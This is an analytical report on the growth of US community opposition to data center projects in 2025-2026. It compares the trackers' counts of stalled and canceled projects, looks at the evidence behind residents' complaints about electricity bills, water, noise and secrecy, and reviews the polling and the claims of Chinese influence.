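Weaker opposition looks like one of the less likely explanations. The evidence better fits the explanation that older disputes inflated the first-quarter count and an ordinary fluctuation followed.

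### Was the surge structural?

In its first-quarter report, Data Center Watch called the surge "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike" because communities had learned how to fight data centers, legislative sessions had created uncertainty about future rules, and the number of opposition groups had more than doubled. If the shift was structural, the number of stalled projects should stay well above its old level even after the surge passes.

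The project count suggests that opposition in the second quarter of 2026 was well above its 2025 level. Data Center Watch counted 45 projects, nearly as many as in all of 2025, when the average was 12 a quarter. Even if 25% of them were old disputes or would have failed anyway, the remaining 34 would be almost three times that average. The dollar values are weaker evidence, since $68 billion is well above the 2025 quarterly average of $39 billion but below the $98 billion of spring 2025.

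The three grounds are not equally strong. Legislative sessions recur every year, so they suggest a seasonal pattern more than a permanent change. The number of groups has stayed high but has almost stopped growing. The claim that communities have learned from one another is the hardest to measure, but the rush of moratoriums, some in places where nobody had proposed a data center, is what one would expect if it were true.

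In January, Vila offered a somewhat different view, telling S&P Global that opposition would probably grow for as long as the data center expansion did. If so, opposition could stop growing when the expansion does. The difference between the two views may not matter much for the next year or two, since companies are still raising their spending plans.

Data Center Watch made a similar claim about spring 2025, when it called the opposition "a sustained and intensifying trend". The dollar total then fell for half a year before reaching a new high. A single quarter, whether weak or record-setting, is therefore poor evidence about whether a structural shift has occurred. If the count stays near 45 projects a quarter for the rest of 2026, the claim of a structural shift will look right. A return to about a dozen would suggest that early 2026 was a spike, or that moratoriums and avoidance had left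 fewer projects to fight.

Data Center Watch doesn't appear to have released third-quarter figures as of early December 2026. If they take as long as the second-quarter figures did, they should come out in late December. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a separate count, in which cancellations doubled in the third quarter and an estimated $64 billion of planned investment came to a halt. That would be surprising if opposition had begun to fade in the spring.

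## Do other counts of stopped projects agree?

Other counts also show opposition stopping far more projects than in 2024, but their totals are much lower than Data Center Watch's, mainly because most of them leave out delays. The two main alternatives come from Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet that runs a data service called Heatmap Pro, and Relae, a climate consultancy that was still called Carbon Direct in July 2026.

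### Heatmap's cancellations

Heatmap Pro found at least 25 US projects canceled over local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. Those 25 projects would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts. Fortune reported more than 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, close to the total for all of 2025. Heatmap doesn't seem to have published a total for the second quarter.

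Cancellations probably grew somewhat less than Heatmap's figures suggest. Heatmap began tracking disputed projects only in spring 2025, according to its *Data Centers Are the New NIMBY Battleground*, and that September it still called its data preliminary and likely an undercount. Its figures for 2023 and 2024 presumably come from searching old news, which can easily miss a project that a developer quietly dropped. Of the 25 cancellations in 2025, 21 came in the second half of the year, after Heatmap had started tracking. But better tracking can't explain all of the growth, because the pace rose again in early 2026, when Heatmap had been collecting cases for most of a year.

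### Relae's list

Relae's count is easier to examine because it has published its rules. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) lists 46 projects in 20 states that opposition canceled or stalled between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. It includes only projects that a large technology or AI company had announced or whose public plans mentioned AI work. Projects with a known capacity had to be at least 100 megawatts. Opposition also had to be a primary or substantial cause of the outcome, so a project that failed for lack of financing or a grid connection didn't qualify, even if residents were protesting at the time.

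That test is stricter as written than Data Center Watch's, but it still requires judgment about motives. Even when a developer gave a business reason for withdrawing, Gutierrez included the project if organized opposition seemed decisive.

The company calls this a cancellation tracker, but 14 of the projects on it had only stalled and three had come back in a modified form. One of those three is Project Blue in Tucson, Arizona, which advanced under the county's jurisdiction after Amazon's cloud division pulled out at the city level. Another is in East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, where the developer cut the plan from 1.7 million square feet to 1.5 million and continued. The rest, about 30 projects, had stopped through 20 withdrawals, seven formal denials and three zoning bans.

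These categories add up to 47 projects, not 46. The extra one may be the Cascade Locks project in Oregon, which Gutierrez considered but excluded because it ended in 2023. The yearly figures in the same report have a bigger discrepancy. They show six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in early 2026, which total more than 50 and so can't come from a list of 46. The report's notes cite Heatmap for these numbers, so the report repeats the claim that cancellations quadrupled in 2025 but doesn't independently confirm it.

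The list of projects isn't fully independent either. Gutierrez started with Data Center Watch, the most comprehensive source, and added cases from Heatmap, trade publications and local news. If Data Center Watch missed a small dispute in a county with no newspaper, Relae probably missed it too.

The report's headline figure of more than $170 billion is the top of a range given later in the text, $137 billion to $172 billion. About half of the projects had a single disclosed value. For others, Gutierrez multiplied the planned capacity by $12 million per megawatt or, if the capacity wasn't available, the floor area by $1,750 per square foot. This method gives $385 million for Amazon's project in Warrenton, Virginia, which has no value in Data Center Watch's first report. Eleven projects had too little information for any estimate.

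A project's estimated value can depend more on whether the estimate covers one phase or the full plan than on the conversion rate. Gutierrez used the full $8.85 billion for a campus that the developer Balico proposed in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, along with a 3,500-megawatt gas plant. At the standard rate, the disclosed 300-megawatt first phase would have come to $3.6 billion.

Relae also has some commercial interest in the subject. It advises large companies, including Microsoft, and in its report it urges developers to spend more on engaging communities early, which is close to the work of its own community impacts team.

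### The third quarter of 2026

Community opposition stopped 16 projects between July and September 2026, compared with seven in the same months of 2025, according to Relae figures in Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*. McLaren gives their value as about $64 billion. (Data Center Watch's first report happened to have the same total, for a different set of projects.)

Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects, seven by formal denial and four by banning data centers in their zoning codes. Developers withdrew the other five. In Relae's earlier list, withdrawals outnumbered denials and bans by two to one. Sixteen projects are too few to establish a trend, but the larger share of denials and bans makes the third-quarter count more reliable in one respect, because when a council votes a project down, readers don't have to guess whether the developer would have given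 up anyway.

The $64 billion total may depend heavily on one project. Relae may have included the $24.7 billion PW Digital Gateway, which QTS abandoned in July. At that value, it would make up 39 percent of the total, and the other 15 projects would average about $2.6 billion each.

Johnson also gives a total of $271 million for all projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024. This must be a mistake for $271 billion, because a total since 2024 can't be smaller than the $64 billion for one quarter. Billions would also fit the earlier report. Adding $64 billion to Gutierrez's upper figure of $172 billion for the period up to mid-May gives $236 billion. The remaining $35 billion would then cover the second half of May, June and any late additions or revised values.

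### Why the totals differ

Data Center Watch and Heatmap both have figures for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, so these are the best periods for comparing the trackers. Heatmap also counts projects that face opposition, whether or not they have stalled. Its *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* reports nearly 100 of these in 2025. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) identified four cancellations in the first weeks of 2026 and four more projects unlikely to go ahead.

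| Count | What it includes | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, contested | Any opposition, whatever the outcome | Nearly 100 | No public figure |
| Data Center Watch, total | Blocked or delayed | 48 ($156 billion) | At least 75 ($130 billion) |
| Data Center Watch, canceled | Cancellations only | 31 | No public figure |
| Heatmap, canceled | Canceled after local opposition | At least 25 (4.7 GW) | More than 20 |
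| Uptime Institute | Canceled, with opposition a key factor | No public figure | Four by February |

For 2025, delays explain most of the gap between the two counts. Data Center Watch counted 48 projects, 23 more than Heatmap's count of cancellations. By Vila's account, 17 of the 48 were only delayed, which leaves a difference of six cancellations. Two teams could easily differ by that much if they read different local papers or disagreed about a developer's motives. The totals are therefore compatible, though the two lists may contain different projects.

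Data Center Watch's and Heatmap's counts are harder to reconcile for the first quarter of 2026. If the same share of Data Center Watch's 75 projects had been canceled as in 2025, there would have been about 48 cancellations, roughly twice as many as Heatmap found. Perhaps delays made up much more of the total than in 2025, or Data Center Watch included smaller projects that Heatmap didn't cover.

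These two periods also give a rough range for how many of the 45 projects that stalled in the second quarter were canceled. Heatmap's first-quarter cancellations equal a little over 25% of Data Center Watch's 75 projects, and the same share of 45 would be about 12. The earlier estimate, based on Vila's split for 2025, was about 29. A dozen cancellations and 45 stalled projects can therefore both be correct for the same quarter, although the true number of cancellations could be more than twice as high.

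Press reports often mix Data Center Watch's counts with Heatmap's. Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* begins with the 48 stalled projects, then quotes Prof. Aldrich on the rise in Heatmap's count of cancellations from six to 25. A reader might wrongly conclude that 25 of the 48 were canceled and 23 delayed. In the same quotation, Aldrich cites 188 opposition groups, a Data Center Watch figure from mid-2025.

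### Delays that become cancellations

The trackers also disagree about when opposition was strongest. Most of Data Center Watch's dollar total for 2025 came in the second quarter, while Heatmap found about four cancellations in the first half of the year and 21 in the second half.

Heatmap's late start may explain part of this, but disputes also take time to end. A county might postpone a vote in May, then reject the project in October. Data Center Watch would record a delay in the second quarter, while Heatmap would record nothing until the fourth.

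So the rise in Relae's count for the third quarter of 2026 doesn't contradict the fall in Data Center Watch's count for the second. Some of the 16 projects that stopped between July and September had probably been in trouble since the winter or spring, when Data Center Watch would have counted them as delayed. For the same reason, the 16 stopped projects are weak evidence about how many new disputes began over the summer.

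### Findings that hold up

Both main methods show the increase from 2024 to 2025. Data Center Watch's count of stalled projects roughly tripled, from 15 to 48, and Heatmap's count of cancellations quadrupled. Both then rose sharply in the first quarter of 2026. Relae's comparison adds some support, and because it compares the third quarters of two years, it avoids any seasonal effect. All three teams may have become better at finding cases as national interest grew, but that alone seems unlikely to explain increases this large.

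The fall between the first and second quarters of 2026 has much less support. Only Data Center Watch's counts show it, because neither Heatmap nor Relae seems to have a public count for the second quarter.

Virginia and Indiana are prominent both in a list of mostly delayed projects and in one of mostly cancelled projects. Virginia had nine of the 16 projects in Data Center Watch's first report, and Indiana had two. Of the 46 projects in Gutierrez's list, Virginia has 11, Indiana seven and Texas five. The lists share some projects, so they don't independently confirm each other. Virginia also attracts an unusually large number of proposals, so these counts don't show that a project is more likely to fail there than elsewhere.

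The ranking changes when projects are measured by dollar value. Industrial Info puts Arizona first on that measure, though the state has only seven canceled or delayed projects. Its list includes projects stopped for any reason, not just opposition. Among projects due to start construction between January 2025 and December 2027, it counts 132 canceled and 54 on hold.

Those 186 projects are worth $97.7 billion, far less than the $156 billion that Data Center Watch gave for 48 projects in 2025, even though Industrial Info's list includes every cause. The two lists cover different periods, and Industrial Info may not count a postponed hearing as a project on hold. It may also value large campuses differently, for example by listing each phase separately. Its average project is worth about $525 million, compared with $3.3 billion for Data Center Watch's. Dollar totals from different trackers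 are therefore much harder to compare than project counts.

Water appears near the top of residents' complaints in more than one study, but the ranking depends on the method. Gutierrez cites a Heatmap Pro analysis of press coverage in which water came up in more than 40 percent of disputes in 2025, ahead of energy use and electricity prices. CRE Daily's summary of the 2025 cancellations, *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*, attributes most of the resistance to environmental and affordability concerns. Gutierrez's report, based on a close reading of nearly 500 documents from seven disputes, identifies secrecy as the dominant argument. Those disputes were chosen for their variety and good documentation, so they can show how an argument over secrecy develops, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is nationally.

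### Criticism of the tallies

The sharpest public criticism is of a different type of estimate. SemiAnalysis objected to the widely repeated claim that half of the data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, and suggested that others were publishing mistakes made with AI research tools. It agreed that delays and cancellations were real, and said it had found several with its own model, including a site for Oracle now delayed until 2029. But it said people were generalizing from such cases when other sites were on schedule. The trackers of local opposition, who count projects and don't claim that half the industry is affected, don't seem to have replied publicly.

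Aldrich raised a more relevant objection, telling Northeastern University that developers facing organized resistance "don't stop building: They relocate." None of the trackers subtracts a project that reappears elsewhere. Gutierrez and Data Center Watch both count Tract's Arizona withdrawal, despite the company's later project nearby. So even if the trackers agree on a number, they could all overstate how much construction the country has lost.

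## Why do residents object, and what does the evidence say?

Residents complain most about bills, water, noise, pollution and secrecy, and many doubt that jobs and taxes make up for these problems. These views spread quickly in 2026. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 US adults, conducted between July 20 and August 9. Half thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38 percent in January. The share who thought they were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 to 54 percent, and for the quality of life of people nearby from 30 to 49 percent. The physical effects of data centers can't have changed that much in seven months, so much of the shift presumably comes from people hearing about them for the first time.

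### Electricity bills

A new data center can raise or lower other customers' bills, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays to expand it.

The best evidence for an increase in household electricity costs comes from PJM, the largest US grid operator, which serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions for capacity, a power plant's promise to be available when demand peaks. It pays every selected plant, including those that have been running for decades, the price set by the most expensive plant needed to meet forecast demand. When supply is tight, a modest rise in forecast demand can therefore raise the price of all the region's capacity, and utilities pass that cost on to households.

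The auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year, and the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated the auction without data centers and attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to them. For the three auctions covering June 2025 to May 2028, it attributed $23.1 billion, or 49 percent of the total, to data centers. That is about $115 a year for each person in the region, although businesses, including the data centers, pay part of it.

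The recalculation probably overstates the long-run effect, because it removes the data centers but keeps the same power plants, some of which might have closed if prices had stayed low. However, much of the demand in the later auctions comes from data centers that so far exist only in forecasts, and households pay for that capacity even if the data centers are never built.

The industry answers that a large new customer helps pay for the existing grid. Suppose a utility has to recover $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center buys another billion kilowatt-hours and the utility doesn't need to build anything, the fixed cost falls to 9.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year to serve the data center and spreads that over all customers, the fixed cost rises to 10.9 cents. In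 this example, other customers gain as long as the expansion costs less than $100 million a year.

Wiser and colleagues (2025), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, found that growth in electricity demand had generally helped hold prices down. Between 2019 and 2024, average prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster. But a state's average price can fall just because data centers, which pay lower rates than households, buy a larger share of the power.

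The two findings are compatible, because the Berkeley data end in 2024 and PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Growth in demand cost little while the grid had spare capacity. PJM's grid no longer does, so residents there have a better case than the national record up to 2024 suggests.

Virginia has more data centers than any other state. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, reached a similar conclusion. It found that data centers were paying their full share of costs under existing rates, but projected that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040, because new plants and lines will cost more than the old ones.

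A utility may also build infrastructure for a campus that closes early or never opens, leaving other customers to pay. Several states have responded with large-load tariffs, which set special rates and contract terms for very big customers.

Some claims far overstate how much electricity data centers need. President Trump said that the AI industry needs more energy than the whole country produces, perhaps almost double. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, rated this Mostly False in Jacobson (2026), *How big an energy drain will AI data centers be?* Data centers will use 11.8 percent of US electricity by 2030, according to a Lawrence Berkeley projection cited in Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*.

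### Water

A data center's water use depends mainly on how it gets rid of heat. Evaporative cooling removes heat by evaporating water in a cooling tower, and the operator has to keep replacing that water. Evaporating a liter removes about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. A data center that drew 100 megawatts around the clock and removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 950,000 gallons a day, about as much as 3,000 average homes use.

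In a closed-loop system, the same liquid circulates past the chips. If fans then blow the heat into the outside air, the site needs very little water after the first filling, but it uses more electricity, especially in hot weather. The term "closed-loop" can mislead, though, because some sites with a sealed loop around the chips still pass the heat to an evaporative tower. Residents can ask how the heat leaves the building to learn which kind of system a project would use.

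Defenders of the industry point to these newer designs. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* says they could cut fresh water use by up to 70 percent. The argument seems to persuade voters. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy organization, net support rose by 31 points after voters learned that modern data centers recycle water and reuse it for up to a decade. But polls like this don't present the opposing argument, which residents would hear at a public hearing.

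Nationally, data centers use little water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, or 48 million gallons a day. American farms withdraw about 118 billion gallons a day for irrigation, more than 2,000 times as much. The power plants that supplied the data centers consumed about 12 times as much water as the data centers themselves, often far away.

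Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, described data centers' water use to Ramakrishnan and Sanders as "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive". Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, a town of some 16,000 people, used 355 million gallons in 2021, or 29 percent of the water the city supplied. Google agreed to pay for $28.5 million of improvements to the water system. High use doesn't by itself prove a shortage, but a town in that position has to plan its wells and reservoirs around one customer.

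The Dalles is not typical. The Virginia commission found that most of the state's data centers used no more water than a large office building, although a few used far more. The strength of the complaint about water therefore depends on the project, and residents can't judge it without knowing the cooling design and the expected water use on the hottest days.

### Noise, air and land

Residents may care more about disruption to their daily lives than about their electricity bills. Harvard's Salata Institute reported on a November 2025 survey in which YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how a large data center in their area would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Support for a data center was more strongly linked to expectations about quality of life than to expectations about electricity prices. It is unclear whether these expectations shape support or follow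 from it, because people who already dislike a project will probably also expect it to make life worse.

Noise comes from cooling fans, which run day and night, and from generators and gas turbines. Many local noise limits use A-weighted decibels, a scale that discounts low frequencies because human ears are less sensitive to them, so a low hum can bother people indoors at night even when the site is within its limit. The Star's *Trump says China is driving anger at US data centres* (2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, reports that people living near an AI facility in Virginia complained of invasive noise, fumes and gas turbines. These residents' accounts don't measure the noise or fumes.

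The Virginia commission found that a third of the state's data centers were near residential areas and called the industrial scale of data centers largely incompatible with residential use. Nobody seems to have published a national set of noise measurements from homes near data centers. Instead, the evidence on noise consists of residents' recordings and diaries and developers' computer models of unbuilt sites.

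Data centers pollute the air mainly through diesel generators and gas turbines. Nearly every data center has diesel generators for power cuts, and operators test them regularly. These generators are dirty, but they run for few hours a year, and the Virginia commission found that actual emissions were well below what permits allowed. Gas turbines that supply a campus full-time are a bigger concern. Developers install them because a grid connection can take years. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone.

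The best-known case is xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which began running on gas turbines in 2024. TIME reported in August 2025 that researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, had found peak nitrogen dioxide levels immediately around the site 79 percent higher than before xAI arrived. The city tested the air on two days that June and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured, but it did not measure ozone. Both results could be right, because a short test can miss a peak, and a peak can rise a lot without the average reaching a dangerous level. Continuous monitoring for a year before and after the turbines start would resolve the question, but few places have it.

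The loss of farmland is also mostly a local complaint. According to a Pew analysis cited by Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 87 percent of existing data centers are in urban areas, but most new ones are planned for rural areas. The United States has about 880 million acres of farmland, so even 1,000 campuses of 400 acres each would take less than 0.05 percent of it. But the loss still matters to a farmer who rents a field that a developer buys, and to neighbors who chose to live beside it.

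There is little evidence on how data centers affect property values. Northern Virginia has the most home sales to study, but its data centers cluster near highways and jobs, which also raise home prices. Homes near data centers could therefore sell for more than homes farther away even if the data centers reduced their value. Sales in a hub are also weak evidence of how a new 70-foot building would affect the value of a rural house facing it. A better test would compare the prices of the same homes before and after a project's announcement.

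### Jobs and tax breaks

Building a data center takes far more workers than running one. The Virginia commission estimated that a typical building of 250,000 square feet takes about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and then employs about 50 people full-time, around half of them contractors. It credited the industry with 74,000 jobs in the state, most of them from construction. That total includes jobs at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages. Construction jobs can last for decades in a hub where companies are always building, but a rural county with one campus will lose most of them when construction ends.

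The financial benefits are easier to see for counties than for states. Local governments collect property tax on the buildings and often on the servers. In the five Virginia localities where the industry is most established, data centers supplied between less than 1 percent and 31 percent of local revenue. But states often exempt servers and other equipment from sales tax, and because companies replace servers every few years, those states keep losing revenue. Virginia gave up $928 million this way in fiscal 2023. Good Jobs First, a group critical of corporate subsidies, reported in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year.

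If all 74,000 Virginia jobs depended on the exemption, the state would have given up about $12,500 per job that year. If half of the investment would have come anyway, the cost per job created by the exemption would double. Developers say they would go to another state without the tax break, and some would, but companies also come to Virginia for its fiber connections and existing customers, so the cost per job is hard to estimate.

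Most Americans aren't convinced by the economic case for data centers. In the July AP-NORC Center poll that Ramakrishnan and Sanders describe, only about two in ten said data centers were extremely or very beneficial for job creation, and about a third saw little or no benefit. Kennedy reports that 24 percent now think data centers are mostly bad for local jobs, up from 15 percent in January, and 21 percent think they are mostly bad for local tax revenue, up from 12 percent. The belief about tax revenue is hard to reconcile with the Virginia figures. Some respondents may have been thinking of the exemptions, or may have opposed data centers so strongly that they answered every question negatively.

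### Secrecy

Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before discussing a site, because landowners raise their prices when they learn that a large technology company is buying, and competitors can learn where it plans to build. But residents may then learn about a project only after officials have been talking to the developer for months. In its September briefing, Data Center Watch listed nondisclosure agreements, undisclosed project terms and tax incentives as reasons for growing calls for disclosure, and noted that some states have restricted the agreements.

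Secrecy also makes it harder to judge the other complaints. The water figures for The Dalles are public only because a newspaper, The Oregonian, asked for them. The city sued to keep them confidential as a Google trade secret and gave up after 13 months. The figures confirmed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water. Residents who assume the worst about an undisclosed figure will sometimes be wrong, but the developer could usually correct them by publishing it.

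### Unease about AI

Some opponents object to what data centers are for. In a June 2026 survey by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, only 8 percent of people who opposed data centers lived near one, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) presents the survey as a sign that opposition to data centers has come to express broader anger about AI.

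The 8 percent figure is weak evidence that distance doesn't matter. Few Americans live near a data center, so few opponents would live near one even if every neighbor objected. Showing that distance doesn't matter would require comparing the rate of opposition among people who live nearby with the rate among everyone else. People can also worry about the noise or cost of a data center that hasn't come to their town yet.

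In an August 2026 poll by Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favors new technology, 26 percent of respondents supported a data center in their community and 46 percent opposed it. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that this was by a wide margin the lowest support among ten types of development. Solar farms, which also cover large areas of rural land, had 47 percent support and 22 percent opposition, so a general dislike of building on open land can't explain most of the opposition to data centers. But solar farms are also quiet and use little water, so the gap may reflect concerns about noise and water use rather than AI.

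Polling is mixed on whether worsening views of AI are behind the recent rise in opposition. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months while views of AI stayed stable. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a report by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that AI's favorability dropped sharply over a longer period, from December 2025 to September 2026. Yet a majority of Navigator's respondents used AI at least once a day. Unease about AI probably adds to the opposition, but many people evidently are willing to use chatbots and still don't want a data center nearby.

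### How many people are opposed?

Most polls in 2026 found that a majority would oppose a local data center, but the share opposed ranged from about a third to three quarters. The 59 percent figure appeared on August 13 in the subheading of TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. The subheading refers to AI data centers "being built in their community" and gives no pollster, date or sample. The figure is plausible because it falls near the middle of the range, but the better-documented polls are more useful.

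Gallup's first poll on the subject found that 71 percent of respondents opposed AI data centers in their area, with 48 percent of all respondents strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). An August poll for Heatmap Pro, which TechRadar also covered, found 75 percent opposed. Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* found a much narrower majority opposed in June. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* used a question similar to Gallup's and found a similar level of opposition.

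| Pollster | Date (2026) | Sample | Where the data center would be | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | US adults | "In your area", to support AI | 71% | 27% |
| Milltown Partners | June | US public | Near their home | 34% | 38% |
| Rasmussen Reports | June | 1,129 likely voters | Near them | 52% | 39% |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | In their area | 61% | – |
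| Public First and ITIF | August | US public | In their community | 46% | 26% |
| Heatmap Pro | Mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | Near their community | 75% | – |
| University of Virginia | – | 3,200 Americans | "In your local area", to support AI | About 65% | Under 20% |

Much of the difference between the polls comes from how many people took a side, which was 98 percent in Gallup's poll but only 72 percent in the Public First and Milltown polls. Among those with an opinion, 72 percent were opposed in Gallup's poll and 64 percent in Public First's, a much smaller gap than the one between 71 and 46 percent among all respondents. Milltown's poll is still an outlier, at 47 percent. Even so, 49 percent of its respondents supported a moratorium on new data centers and only 16 percent opposed one.

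Mentioning AI in the question doesn't seem to make a consistent difference. Gallup and the University of Virginia both mentioned it, and their results fall between Annenberg's and Heatmap's.

CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports that few respondents to a June 2026 poll said they knew a lot about data centers. Opinions based on so little information could shift either way when a real project arrives. Residents might learn, for example, that it would pay for a new school or that its turbines would stand 300 yards from their homes.

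The trend in opposition is clearer than its level, because each pollster's own results have moved the same way. Opposition in Annenberg's surveys rose from 49 percent in March to 61 percent by July. Change Research (2026) found 64 percent opposed in December 2025 and 73 to 74 percent in April. Masley (2026) notes in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* that Heatmap's polling found voters evenly split in August 2025 and 71 percent opposed by May 2026. In late August, about half of Americans told YouGov that new data centers were bad for the country (*Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community*, 2026). The latest poll, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, from November 23, found opposition five points higher than in the firm's June poll. None of these polls suggests that the second-quarter fall in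 Data Center Watch's count happened because public opinion softened.

### The split by party

Democrats oppose data centers more than Republicans do, but the gap is smaller than on many environmental questions. In the Annenberg survey, 69 percent of Democrats, 54 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of independents opposed new local data centers. In Heatmap's August poll, opposition exceeded support by 75 points among Democrats, 65 among independents and 43 among Republicans. Among rural voters, who have recently leaned Republican, opposition led by 63 points.

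Whether most Republicans are opposed depends on the poll. In a July survey by Politico and Public First, only 33 percent of 2024 Trump voters opposed data center development within three miles of their home, compared with 53 percent of Harris voters, according to Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Three miles probably sounds closer to most people than "your area", so that wording should produce more opposition. Public First's method, perhaps its use of a neutral option, is a more likely reason for the low figure, since its poll with ITIF also produced one.

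Unusually, conservative Republicans are closer to Democrats on local data centers than moderate Republicans are. Spotlight PA reports that 53 percent of conservative Republicans oppose them, compared with 44 percent of moderate ones. Environmental concern probably doesn't explain this, since only about four in ten Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with two thirds of Democrats. Conservatives may instead object to large companies, outside control of local land, or tax breaks. Most voters in both parties favored limiting the number of new data centers in the AP-NORC poll.

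### Is China behind the opposition?

Trump and other Republicans have blamed China for the opposition, although Trump first rejected the idea. In May 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said of the opposition, "It's not organic and local, some of this is foreign-sourced dark money" (Brumfiel, *The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026). On June 4, the Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee warned that China was behind a campaign against data centers. Trump dismissed the claim the same day (Washington Examiner, *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US*, 2026). By September 10, he was telling Fox News host Laura Ingraham that "a lot of people say that it's a China PR thing."

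PolitiFact reviewed the main reports on Chinese influence and concluded on September 23 that Trump and other Republicans had exaggerated China's role in the opposition to data centers. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes PolitiFact's findings, describes the opposition as a movement that crosses party lines and reaches nearly every state. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations told PolitiFact that evidence of an influence attempt doesn't show that the attempt succeeded, and that foreign actors exploit the debate rather than create it.

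There is evidence of Chinese attempts to stir up opposition. Brumfiel reports that OpenAI banned a group of probably Chinese accounts that had used ChatGPT in the winter of 2025–26 to write posts against data centers. OpenAI believed that a private Chinese company working for provincial governments ran the accounts. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that the social network X found about 200 suspected Chinese accounts posting against data centers. Chinese state media have also criticized American data centers. *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* (Owen, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that actors linked to the Chinese Communist Party have aggressively amplified opponents while Beijing subsidizes data centers at home.

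None of this shows that the posts changed many minds. Graphika, a company that analyzes online networks, saw no organized or large-scale influence effort, according to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*. Masley reviewed the evidence and similarly concluded that the bot accounts were ineffective and the foreign-funded groups were mostly marginal, though those groups had helped block projects in one or two places.

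The claims about foreign money are weaker than they sound. In the most widely cited report, the Bitcoin Policy Institute said that foreign billionaires had put more than $2 billion into advocacy groups that oppose data centers. Large advocacy groups work on many issues, so the total doesn't show how much they spent opposing data centers. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, has acknowledged that "there is an organic opposition to data centers." The energy advocacy group Power the Future said in another report that the Sierra Club was under investigation for secretly taking Chinese and Russian money. PolitiFact found no evidence of a formal investigation or charges.

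The timing also counts against the theory. Axios describes a letter citing an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia. That estimate probably comes from Data Center Watch's first report, in which the delayed Virginia projects with known values total $45.9 billion. The report covered disputes up to March 2025, months before the accounts that OpenAI banned were active. Foreign posts could have contributed to the later swing in national polls, but residents in Culpeper and Prince William counties were already fighting data centers without them.

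## How do opponents stop a project, and how do developers respond?

Residents rarely have the legal power to refuse a data center, so they usually win by persuading the officials who do. Sometimes they win by finding an error in an approval or by delaying a project until the developer gives up. Developers have responded with lawsuits, smaller plans, money and outreach. Lawsuits have the clearest record of changing outcomes, but few cases are known, and a prominent one in Nashville has so far failed.

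### From first notice to the hearing

State laws generally require a local government to announce a rezoning hearing in advance, for example in a newspaper or by letter to nearby landowners, but officials may have known about the project long before then. *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026) reports that state, county, city and utility officials knew about a proposed campus in Hermantown, Minnesota, a suburb of Duluth, for a year before residents found out. The city released internal emails confirming this after an environmental group filed a public records request. Documents showing the extent of the project came out only days before a rezoning vote in October 2025.

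A records request is one of the few legal tools residents have this early. A nondisclosure agreement doesn't normally override a public records law. But many of these laws exempt trade secrets, so a city can release its emails and still withhold figures on power and water.

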